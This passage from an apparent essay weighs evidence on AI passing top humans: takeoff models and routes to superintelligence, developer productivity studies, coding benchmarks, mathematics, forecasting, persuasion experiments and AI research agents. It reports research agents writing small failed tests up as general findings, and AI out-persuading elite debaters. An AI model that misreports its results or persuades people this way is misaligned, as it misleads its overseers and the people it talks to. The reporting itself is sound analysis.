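$$T(z) = 3.7^{\,z/3.1}$$

so each SD multiplies taste by about 1.5. This is a fairly mild tail. The best of 2 million people, at 4.9 SDs, would have about 8 times the median's taste. An AI system's position in SDs rises in proportion to the logarithm of its effective compute, as in Greenblatt's second model, and the formula continues to apply after the system passes the best human.

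The model describes the stages beyond human level as multiples of the gaps between people:

- An Automated Coder can replace all the coding staff of a leading AI project.
- A Superhuman AI Researcher has research taste equal to the top human researcher's and can automate AI research completely.
- A Superintelligent AI Researcher is ahead of the project's top human researcher by twice the gap between that person and the median researcher.
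- A Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
- An artificial superintelligence, or ASI, is ahead of the best humans by twice the gap between them and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks.

These definitions specify how far above the best humans a "superhuman" system must be, which a contest win can't do, but the distance depends on the unit. Suppose the top researcher at a company is 3.1 SDs above the median. The Superintelligent AI Researcher is above the top researcher by twice that gap, which puts it at 9.3 SDs, where the formula gives it $3.7^3$, or about 51, times the median researcher's taste. If the gap is instead measured in taste, the top researcher's 3.7 is 2.7 above the median's 1, and adding twice that gap to 3.7 gives only 9.1 times the median.

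One reviewer of the model doubted that a system 9 SDs above the median would find research ideas 50 times as good. AI Futures Project's reply relies on a survey of 12 people, which it says to take "with a huge grain of salt". It used the answers to compare the growth in taste per SD from the 90th percentile to the top with the growth per SD from the median to the top. A ratio of 1 would mean that taste grows at the same rate throughout. The median ratio was 1.01 if the respondents had 1,000 researchers in mind, and 0.95 if they had 100 in mind.

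The survey supports the shape of the curve within the human range, though only with the impressions of a dozen people. It doesn't support the essay on Einstein's suggestion that returns rise sharply near the top. But the best of 1,000 researchers is only about 3 SDs above the median, so a value at 9 SDs is three times as far from the median as anything the respondents were asked to judge. The model includes an upper limit on taste, which eventually slows growth, but nobody has evidence about where that limit is.

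Taste matters so much to the forecast because better taste speeds up the research that improves it. Let $S$ stand for software efficiency, the part of effective compute that comes from better algorithms. If hardware and coding ability stay fixed, the model reduces to roughly

$$\frac{dS}{dt} \propto S^{1-\beta}\,T, \qquad T \propto S^{m}$$

Here $\beta$ describes how much harder further improvements get as the easy ones run out, and $m$ is the number of times taste doubles with each doubling of effective compute. Substituting the second relation into the first gives a growth rate proportional to $S^{m-\beta}$. If $m$ is larger than $\beta$, each doubling comes faster than the last, which is known in the model as a taste-only singularity. If $m$ is smaller, progress continues but each doubling takes longer.

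With median settings, each doubling takes 20 percent longer than the one before. If the first took 6 months, the next would take 7.2 and the one after that 8.6. In 38 percent of simulations the doublings get faster, and in 17 percent each takes less than 70 percent as long as the one before. At exactly 70 percent, with a first doubling of 6 months, infinitely many doublings would fit into 20 months unless a physical limit stopped them first.

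The value of $m$ comes from how quickly AI systems have moved through the human range on various measures, so a slow crossing lowers the forecast for what happens above that range. The dispute about Yudkowsky's chart therefore matters for the forecast as well as for history. The problem of units also affects the forecast. A crossing that was slow because the range was wide in SDs would lead to a different value of $m$ than one that was slow because each SD took a lot of compute.

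Eli Lifland, one of the model's developers, gives a 30 percent chance that ASI will follow an Automated Coder within one year and a 60 percent chance within three. The model gives 26 and 43 percent with his settings, and he raised those figures mainly because it leaves out the automation of hardware production and the wider economy. His colleague Daniel Kokotajlo considers it the best model of its kind but trusts it less on this period than on when coding will be automated. AI Futures Project acknowledges that many of the model's settings are guesses, so the percentages are better evidence of its developers' uncertainty than of the true odds.

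### Routes and frictions beyond human level

Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind set a different target, artificial superintelligence, which they describe informally as a system more capable than large organisations of people. They discuss four routes to it from human-level AI: continued scaling of the same kind of system, a change of paradigm such as a new architecture or training method, large collectives of AI agents, and recursive improvement, in which AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors. Developers could pursue these routes at the same time.

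The route through collectives doesn't require any single system to surpass the best human. When AI research becomes fully automatic, Greenblatt's roughly 20,000 fast AI researchers, each only about as good as the tenth-best human, would do the work of a million people of that quality. They might outperform any human laboratory even if AI took years longer to match the best human, unless the work depended on ideas that only the best researcher would have. The third premise therefore matters less in practice for tasks that many workers can share.

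The first friction for scaling is money. The estimate of tenfold annual growth in effective compute combines three factors. Computing power per dollar grows 1.5 times a year, investment 2.5 times, and algorithmic efficiency 3 times. If investment stopped growing, the other two would give 4.5 times a year, and each OOM would take about a year and a half. Going from the 99th percentile to the best human would then take about 5 years instead of 3.3 in the rank model, and 3.2 instead of 2.1 in the SD model. Progress over time would slow near the top, even though reaching it would take no more compute than before.

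Diminishing returns can also slow progress. Under Altman's logarithmic rule, exponential growth in compute produces only linear progress. Genewein and colleagues don't claim to know whether ability follows such a rule or rises in proportion to effective compute. They note that scaling laws have predicted performance well over limited ranges, often with a steep phase followed by a plateau, but that simple versions sometimes fail.

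Recursive improvement could in principle overcome both frictions. If the growth rate rises in proportion to ability, each doubling takes half as long as the last, and the equation reaches infinity at a finite date, which no physical process does. Genewein and colleagues expect frictions to bend such a curve into an S-shape well before then, but say that nobody knows where the bend would begin. They think growth could continue without major obstacles until at least the end of the decade, or the current paradigm could reach its natural limits by then.

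Falling costs are easier to predict than new abilities. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year, even without more investment. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. A system that first beats a human champion at a thousand times the champion's fee would cost about the same as the champion five years later. Newer models might need much more computation per task, which would slow the decline for the most demanding work, but the system that beat the champion would keep getting cheaper to run.

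## From contest problems to software work

Contest entrants and professional developers both write code, so contest skill should carry over to software jobs more easily than to most other work. The fourth premise is that what holds for tasks that can be checked automatically also holds for other skills. If this premise fails within programming, there is little reason to expect it to hold for law or biology.

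A contest problem specifies exactly what a correct program must do. The entrant starts with an empty file, hidden tests determine whether the program is correct, and nobody has to read it again. A software job often starts with a vague request, and part of the work is finding out what the customer needs. The new code has to fit into a codebase that other people wrote over many years, partly by unwritten rules. It also has to be maintainable, so that other people can understand and change it later. Tests cover some of this, but they don't measure whether the design is good or whether the feature was worth building.

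Anthropic describes how its engineers' tasks change as they gain experience. A new employee might fix a broken export button. A more experienced one might find out why the network slows down under heavy load, and the most senior ones decide what the team should build next quarter. Contest problems are far harder than fixing a button, but in both cases someone else has already decided what needs doing.

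### How errors add up over a long job

Software jobs also take longer than contest problems, and small error rates matter more in long jobs. Suppose a job takes 100 steps, every step has to be right, and each one succeeds 99 percent of the time, independently of the others. The chance of getting the whole job right is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

A system that gets one step in a hundred wrong would fail at nearly two thirds of jobs that require 100 correct steps in a row. If a job required 1,000, the system would succeed about once in 23,000 tries.

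This calculation treats every error as final, but developers find and fix many of their mistakes. If checks catch a share $c$ of the errors and the developer repairs all of those, the chance of getting $n$ steps right becomes

$$\left(1 - 0.01(1 - c)\right)^n$$

| Share of errors caught | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.004% |
| 50% | 61% | 0.7% |
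| 90% | 90% | 37% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% |

A system that catches 90 percent of its errors can take on jobs ten times as long with the same chance of success, even if it makes mistakes at the same rate as before. Success on long projects therefore depends on checking at least as much as on getting each step right the first time.

Some errors, however, are hard to check for. A test can catch a crash, but an awkward design may cause no trouble until someone tries to change the code a year later. If each step has a 1 percent chance of error, and checks catch every error except the fifth that are of this kind, the chance of success is 82 percent over 100 steps and only 14 percent over 1,000. Adding reviewers helps if they miss different errors. Two reviewers who each catch 70 percent of errors together catch 91 percent if their misses are independent, but still only 70 percent if they miss the same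 ones. That is a particular risk when copies of one model review each other's work.

### Jobs with a reliable check

AI systems have had their most impressive software results on tasks with measurable outcomes. In Anthropic's test of speeding up training code, Claude's average speedup rose from about threefold to about 52-fold in under a year. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic calls Claude superhuman at this part of research.

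That seems fair as a comparison with a skilled person's working day, but it doesn't mean that training AI models has become 52 times faster. Anthropic warns that the multiple depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. It considers the comparisons between models, and with the human researcher, more informative than the number. The task is also very similar to a contest in AtCoder's heuristic division, since the model can rewrite the code, time it and try again until the score stops improving.

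A much larger job had a similarly good check. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes using Claude to translate Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig into Rust. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments, in 1,448 files. Many of its bugs came from mistakes in freeing memory, and Rust's compiler can reject many such mistakes before the program runs. Sumner, who created Bun, estimated that a small team would need a year for the rewrite. He ran the Claude agents for 11 days and spent most of that time monitoring them.

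He first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Bun's existing patterns in Rust, and Claude wrote up the discussion as a guide. After a trial on three files, he ran 64 copies of Claude in parallel. One copy translated a file, at least two others looked for faults, and another applied the corrections. The reviewing copies saw only the changed code, not the reasoning behind it, and were told to assume the code was wrong. In one case, the new code compiled and looked plausible, but a reviewing copy found that it freed memory that another library was still using.

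According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the first draft took about two days, and none of it compiled. Claude then fixed about 1,600 compiler errors in about 12 hours. If each of the 1,448 files had a 99 percent chance of being right and no errors were corrected, the whole port would work about once in two million tries. The port worked because the compiler, the reviewing copies of Claude, and Bun's test suite of a million individual checks exposed the errors. The tests were in TypeScript, so Sumner could run them on both the old and new versions.

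During those days, Sumner contributed mainly by correcting how the agents worked. Early on, the agents shared one copy of the code and kept undoing each other's work with commands that reset files. He had Claude forbid those commands in the agents' instructions and divided the agents among four copies of the code. When he found a recurring fault, he changed the instructions that had produced it instead of repairing the code by hand.

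According to Willison (2026), the work before the merge cost around $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, or about 31 cents per line of the original. Sumner says that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has run on the Rust version since 17 June and that barely anyone noticed the change. Willison found a newer version of Bun in his own installation of Claude Code than the latest public release, which supports Sumner's claim.

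Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he isn't a neutral witness. A bigger reason for caution is that the old code already specified nearly everything the new code should do. Sumner also kept its structure on purpose, leaving most of the tidying for later. The port is strong evidence that one person with agents can do a team's work when a full description and a thorough test suite already exist. It did not test the ability to decide what the software should do, which creating Bun had also required.

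In another example, Anthropic reports that Claude made more than 800 fixes in April 2026, which together cut one class of errors in the company's programming interface by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Here too, the error count showed whether the fixes were working.

### How much faster developers work

Successful projects are a biased sample, because people write about the ones that go well. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that avoids this problem, which METR ran between February and June 2025. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, in open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. A simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI for each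 task. When allowed AI, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20 percent. But tasks took 19 percent longer when the developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent. Outside experts' predictions were even further off, with economists expecting a cut of 39 percent and machine-learning experts 38 percent.

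Unlike contest problems, the projects were large and long-running, averaging ten years old and more than 1.1 million lines of code. The developers knew them so well that AI had little to add, and they said it missed important unwritten knowledge about them. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions and spent 9 percent of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. Becker and colleagues consider these factors likely causes of the slowdown, but the trial was too small to measure each one separately. They also say the result is consistent with large speedups on small new projects or in unfamiliar code.

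METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, more than 800 tasks and newer tools. The ten developers who returned from the first trial took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI, with an interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. The 47 new developers took an estimated 4 percent less, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. Both intervals include no effect, but METR (2026) thinks AI probably sped developers up and that the trial understated the speedup.

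The trial missed many of the people and tasks that benefit most from AI. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without it, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. If all tasks were equally long without AI, and AI halved the time for a third of them without affecting the rest, it would save developers a sixth of their total time. But the trial would find no effect if they withheld every task that AI sped up. Some developers also ran several agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

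*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers a longer period and more people, all at one medium-sized software company. It followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. A pull request is a proposed set of changes that other developers can review before it enters the codebase. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged each month.

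The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. That increase includes the effects of everything else that changed at the company over the same period. He and colleagues therefore compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI with the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI raised output to 1.46 times what it would otherwise have been. Output rose by only about 12 percent when a developer started using the tools, and the rest of the gain built up as they used them more. Two stricter methods gave smaller effects that weren't statistically significant at the usual threshold, though these methods may underestimate a benefit that grows over time.

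The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 changed lines, so the developers weren't simply splitting the same work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. But the benefit differed greatly between newer and older projects. In projects the company had started since 2022, adopting AI raised output by 44 percent, while in older ones the estimate was 12 percent and could have been chance. METR's first trial took place in large old codebases, so the two studies conflict less than they appear to from their headline figures. The company had many new projects and no limits on spending for AI tools, so He and colleagues regard their estimates as closer to an upper bound than an industry average.

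### From code to finished products

More pull requests don't necessarily mean more finished software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, through three generations of AI tools. The first completed code as the developer typed, the second worked alongside the developer as an interactive agent, and the third carried out whole tasks alone. The study compared each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active one from the same calendar week a year earlier, when AI tools were less widespread. The table gives the cumulative effect of all three generations.

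| Measure | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180 percent, but releases rose by only 30 percent. In the four large app marketplaces the study also covered, the number of new apps had grown since mid-2025, though by very different amounts, but the total use of new apps in their first three months hadn't grown in any of them.

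Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by the human work that remains between writing code and releasing it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the AI's output and human effort at each stage. This number describes how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of the other, and 0.25 means not very easily. If the two inputs have equal weight, a stage's output $Y$ depends on the amount of code $X$ and the human effort $H$ as follows:

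$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}X^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

The exponent comes from the elasticity, since $(0.25 - 1)/0.25 = -3$. If both inputs start at 1 and human effort stays the same, doubling the code raises output by 21 percent, and ten times as much code raises it by 26 percent. An infinite amount would add hardly anything more. If the result then passes through a second stage of the same kind, the 26 percent gain shrinks to 10 percent. The equal weights are only for illustration, but the calculation shows how an enormous increase in code can lead to a small increase in releases.

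The same pattern could appear whether the system is brilliant or mediocre. Releases would rise slowly if it wrote better code than any human but people still had to review every change at their old speed. They would also rise slowly if its code were poor and people spent the time they saved on repairing it. Developers may also use AI to write code they wouldn't otherwise have bothered to write. Anthropic says its staff now build exploratory tools and fix old problems that would otherwise have gone unfixed. This work may be useful without leading to a release. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the new apps are worse or people are slow to find them, and their data leave out software that companies write for internal use.

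He and colleagues observed the strain on review directly. Pull requests at the company grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The company got more code through partly by having people review a smaller share of it. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39 to 21 percent. The share with automated review rose from about 19 to 84 percent.

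### Whether maintainers would accept the code

Direct evidence of code quality helps distinguish a slow review process from a weak programmer. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that undid earlier changes stayed about flat. That is some evidence against a sudden fall in quality, but code can work for months and still be hard to maintain. Merging is even weaker evidence of quality, since *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79 percent of the merged open-source pull requests that people wrote with AI received no review or comment from anyone else.

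FrontierCode is a benchmark that tests whether a project's maintainers would accept a model's changes. More than 20 maintainers of open-source projects wrote its 150 tasks, spending over 40 hours on each, and set the conditions for accepting a solution (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). Some conditions are ordinary tests of whether the program works. Others limit which files the model may change, or use a language model to judge whether the code follows the project's conventions. If the model writes its own tests, those must fail on the unrepaired code, since a test that passes before the repair doesn't detect the fault. A solution that breaks any essential condition scores zero.

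One task asked for a single function that would print every warning in a program. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the function, but when a warning ran to several lines, it used the function only for the first line and printed the rest directly. The output was exactly right, so a contest would have accepted the program. But the program didn't meet the maintainer's conditions, and if someone later changed the function to send warnings to a file, only the first line of these longer warnings would go there.

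In June 2026, Opus 4.8 scored highest, with 51.8 percent on all 150 tasks, 34.3 percent on the hardest 100 and 13.4 percent on the hardest 50. These figures imply about 87 percent on the easiest 50 and 55 percent on the middle 50, assuming its best scores all came from the same reasoning setting. The widely quoted 13.4 percent covers only the hardest third. Opus 4.8 met maintainers' standards on most of the easier tasks, and newer models may well do better on the hard ones.

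Cognition, the company behind FrontierCode, sells a coding agent called Devin, so it has a commercial interest in how customers judge coding ability and in a test that makes older benchmarks look inadequate. It keeps the tasks private so that they don't leak into training data, but this also makes the grading hard for outsiders to check. Lu and colleagues say their grading accepts 81 percent fewer wrong solutions than a rival benchmark's does. They give no scores for human developers, so the results don't show how models compare with professionals. A good programmer who had never seen these projects might also break many of the maintainers' rules.

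METR's evidence supports the same conclusion, and METR does not share the commercial interest. Lu and colleagues cite its experiments, in which models with high scores on benchmarks like SWE-bench often wrote changes that maintainers would reject. Becker and colleagues saw early signs of the same problem in 2025. Agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the main part of a solution for the projects in the trial, but they left out documentation or important tests, or ignored the projects' style rules.

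Models also seem to be improving on less precisely defined work. Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded in 76 percent of its staff's most open-ended coding sessions in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Many of its staff think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and is now about as good. Another copy of Claude judged whether the sessions succeeded, and the staff didn't compare the code blind, so the trend is more convincing than the exact level. If the trend is roughly right, the fourth premise is partly true within coding. Skill has spread to tasks without a complete test, but systems reached the human level on them later than on contest problems, and there is no good evidence yet that they have passed the best engineers.

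### AI research inside the laboratories

AI companies use their own systems more heavily than almost anyone, so their work should show early whether better coding leads to faster progress. Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026. In the second quarter of that year, the typical engineer there merged eight times as many lines a day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that Claude Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic expects the real gain to be somewhat lower. METR's first trial gives good reason to agree, since the developers in it thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

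In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's research and development, up from under 1 percent in February. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) also uses the word "leads" in its scale, which rates more than sixty AI research tasks from 0 to 5. At level 4, "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result. At level 5, it needs little or no human involvement. Epoch AI calls its ratings quite subjective, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind its figure.

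Even if the 26 percent is accurate, it doesn't imply that research now moves twice as fast. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, says that the parts of a job that don't speed up limit the whole. If a share $a$ of the work becomes $s$ times as fast and the rest stays the same, the total speedup is

$$\frac{1}{(1 - a) + a/s}$$

If the work Claude leads used to take 26 percent of everyone's time and now takes none, the total speedup is 1/0.74, or about 1.35. To double the pace this way, AI would have to do half of the work entirely on its own. The real speedup could be larger, because Claude also helps with tasks it doesn't lead. If those went 1.3 times as fast, the total speedup would be about 1.76. The real speedup could also be smaller, because supervising Claude takes time and experiments still have to wait for computers.

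Human code review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic too. The company has introduced an automated reviewer, which it estimates would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its claude.ai website.

The evidence on the overall pace doesn't establish a sustained doubling either. METR estimates that Anthropic's internal capability index has lately risen 1.9 times as fast as before, but the true figure could be as low as about 1.3. That is close to the speedup Amdahl's law gives for the 26 percent alone. A much larger speedup would require AI to take over more of the work that people still do, including reviewing code and choosing which experiments to run.

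## Mathematics, forecasting, persuasion and research judgement

Outside programming, skills differ greatly in how reliably answers can be checked. A proof checker can accept or reject a mathematical proof, events eventually show which forecast was closer, and a survey can measure how far a conversation changed someone's mind, but whether a research paper was worth writing is a matter of expert opinion. The results only roughly fit the order we would expect if AI skill were limited by how reliable these checks are, with AI systems furthest ahead of people in mathematics and furthest behind in research.

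### Mathematics

The International Mathematical Olympiad gives school students six problems worth seven points each. In 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI both scored 35 of the 42 points, just enough for a gold medal. The olympiad's coordinators marked Google DeepMind's answers, while OpenAI had three former medalists mark its answers. About a tenth of the students won gold and five got full marks, so both systems were far above the average contestant but below the best. Because the contestants are school students, these results don't show how either system compares with research mathematicians.

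Unsolved problems are a better test of that. Genewein and colleagues list several results from AI systems on such problems. OpenAI's system constructed a proof that a solution to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. Claude and an OpenAI system produced what Genewein and colleagues call "candidate refutations" of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption that certain logic problems take exponentially longer to solve as they grow. OpenAI has also released 722 mathematical manuscripts in a single batch, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026).

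These results have been verified to varying degrees. Many of the manuscripts come with a proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics whose checker tests every logical step. A proof that passes is almost certainly valid, but a person still has to confirm that the theorem written in Lean is the one the manuscript claims to prove, because a system could leave out a condition and prove something easier. OpenAI warns that the manuscripts without Lean proofs may contain errors, according to The Next Web. If a specialist needed a week to check each manuscript, checking all 722 would take one person about 14 years.

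A correct proof of a famous conjecture means that a system has done something the best mathematicians tried and failed to do. Success on an obscure problem means less, because the problem may have stayed open only for lack of interest. A list of solved problems also leaves out the failures, so readers can't tell whether a system solved 50 open problems after trying 100 or after trying 10,000, though the first system would be much stronger.

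Even so, AI has improved greatly at mathematics since 2025. Within about a year, systems went from being unable to match the best teenagers on set problems to producing at least some formally checked results on problems that nobody had solved. AI is now better than most experts at proving stated theorems, and has probably passed the best human on particular problems. Neither Lean nor an olympiad measures the separate skill of choosing which theorems are worth proving.

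### Forecasting

A forecaster who gives an event a 70 percent chance isn't necessarily wrong if it doesn't happen, so it takes a long record to tell good forecasters from lucky ones. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average of $(f - o)^2$, where $f$ is the forecast probability and $o$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. If an event's true chance is $p$, the expected score is

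$$p(1 - p) + (f - p)^2$$

The first term comes from chance, and the second is the forecaster's error. For an event with a true chance of 70 percent, the perfect forecast scores 0.21 on average and a forecast of 60 percent scores 0.22. The gap between the two forecasters would reach twice its standard error after about 340 independent questions of this kind, which is more than many forecasting tournaments have.

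The strongest human comparison group is superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters*, tested models on 464 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. The best models seemed to beat the combined forecast of the human crowd but were significantly worse than superforecasters. Wilson and Bash, who work for Metaculus, describe an early 2025 tournament in which ten professional forecasters clearly beat a field of bots on the same 100 questions.

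The review *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that by October 2025, GPT-4.5 had a Brier score of 0.101 on ForecastBench, a continuously updated test, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters. If the superforecasters' probabilities had been exactly right, that gap would mean GPT-4.5 was typically off by about 14 percentage points. It was already more accurate than the median member of the public.

Metaculus also runs a seasonal Cup that anyone can enter. The review gives the ranks of bots built on widely available models. I list these next to the bots' ranks among people who answered more than three quarters of the questions.

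| Cup | Model behind the bot | Rank among all entrants | Rank among regular forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37th of 551 | 37th of 51 |
| Fall 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23rd of 539 | 23rd of 42 |
| Spring 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33rd of 1,130 | 33rd of 54 |

The bots finished in the top 3 to 7 percent of all entrants but slightly below the middle of the regular forecasters. Most entrants answer only a few questions, which gives them little chance to score well. The same performance can look expert or ordinary depending on the comparison group, as with GPT-4's bar exam result.

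More specialised systems have done better, and in 2026 an AI system won a seasonal Cup for the first time. It beat every human in that tournament, but luck plays a large part in who finishes first. Longer comparisons with the best forecasters are closer to a tie. In its tournament from January to April 2026, Metaculus scored 173 bots on 297 questions, and the professionals stayed ahead by a small margin. Scott Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a Metaculus chart on which AI still looked far behind the professionals in May.

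The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* concludes that the results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. If a system from Cassi AI and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a difference as large as the one observed would arise by chance about 41 percent of the time. For two entries from xAI, the figures were 16 and 15 percent. The institute plans a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

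Some of this accuracy may come from copying prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price works as a forecast. Many ForecastBench questions are taken from these markets, and forecasters can see the price. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* reports that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a stake in the dispute, but an independent analysis, *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026), raises a similar problem. It checked all 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by 11 August and found that none had beaten the market price after correcting for the number of tests, and 442 had done worse.

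The two that came closest were Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters' median. If neither adds much to the price, their parity on these questions is weak evidence of which forecasts better without one. With 527 tests at the usual 5 percent threshold, about 26 forecasters would seem to beat the price by luck alone. Correcting for this requires much stronger evidence from each forecaster, which also makes a small advantage hard to detect. AI forecasters have passed the average person and most regular forecasters and are about level with trained experts, but there is no good evidence yet that they have a lasting lead over the best forecasters.

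### Persuasion

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with five groups of human persuaders. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI without being told which, and then rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The table shows how many points further each human group moved opinions than the control conversations did, and how many points further still the AI models moved them.

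| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Effect in points | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from a tournament of 1,154 | 87 | 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Topics a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Returning elite debaters | 43 | Two 4-hour coaching sessions as well | 9.7 | 4.1 |

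The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics themselves and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000. In the coaching sessions, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at each point in their old conversations. Afterwards they made 54 percent more factual claims per conversation, but the improvement in their results was small enough to be due to chance.

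Elite debaters moved opinions 3.6 points further than random online workers did, and AI moved them 4.6 points further than the debaters did. No individual was reliably more persuasive than AI. The highest estimate for any person was 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for AI.

Much of the models' lead seems to come from writing longer replies faster. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a reply of 54 words, while the models produced 294 words almost at once. When Hackenburg and colleagues made AI models write messages of about the debaters' length and wait about as long before sending them, the models only tied with the coached debaters. The restriction cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12, and across all the groups, those that made more claims persuaded more. Because the experiment restricted length and speed together, it can't show how much each contributed.

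Whether this counts as superhuman persuasion depends on whether AI is allowed to respond at its natural speed. It would have that speed in a real text conversation, so the lead matters in practice. But the tie suggests that the models were no better than a well-prepared debater at choosing what to say in 50 words.

In another experiment, an AI system was also better than professional canvassers at persuading people to donate. Participants talked with Claude Opus 4.6 or with canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with the control conversations, Claude increased the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers increased it by 6.6 pence.

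When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later. The human persuaders also couldn't paste in prepared answers or type while waiting for a reply. The experiments didn't include speech or meetings in person. Experienced negotiators, or friends whom the listener already trusts, might do better than debaters.

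### Research judgement

Research questions are harder to score because part of the skill is deciding what would count as an answer. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One question was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when data in a table no longer match the kind a model was trained on. Those researchers then graded the agents' work as conference reviewers would. The agents couldn't look up the researchers' findings because they weren't public.

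Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use and separate money for experiments. The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired rented machines that kept crashing and ran hundreds of experiments. Before the study, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered the question expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

The authors nevertheless rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They found the agents' initial ideas reasonable and similar to their own first approaches. But the agents discarded those ideas after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data, then wrote up the failures as if they were general findings. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. The other rejected six approaches within 14 hours and never tried a fundamentally different one, though it had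 110 hours left.

Automatic reviewers told the agents about many of the faults that the human experts later found. In fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own review system never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. A rerun of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software had similar problems, although that agent spent its whole budget in just over two days.

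Two papers are a small sample, and the graders had their own preferred answers and knew that an AI had written the work. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that self-improving AI will soon lead to runaway superintelligence. They released the reviews and much of the agents' work so that others can check their interpretation. A bigger limitation is that the study had no human control group. The original papers took months, and nobody gave an ordinary researcher the same question, budget and six days. The results place the agents' work well below a good conference paper, but they don't establish whether the agents did worse than the average researcher would have.

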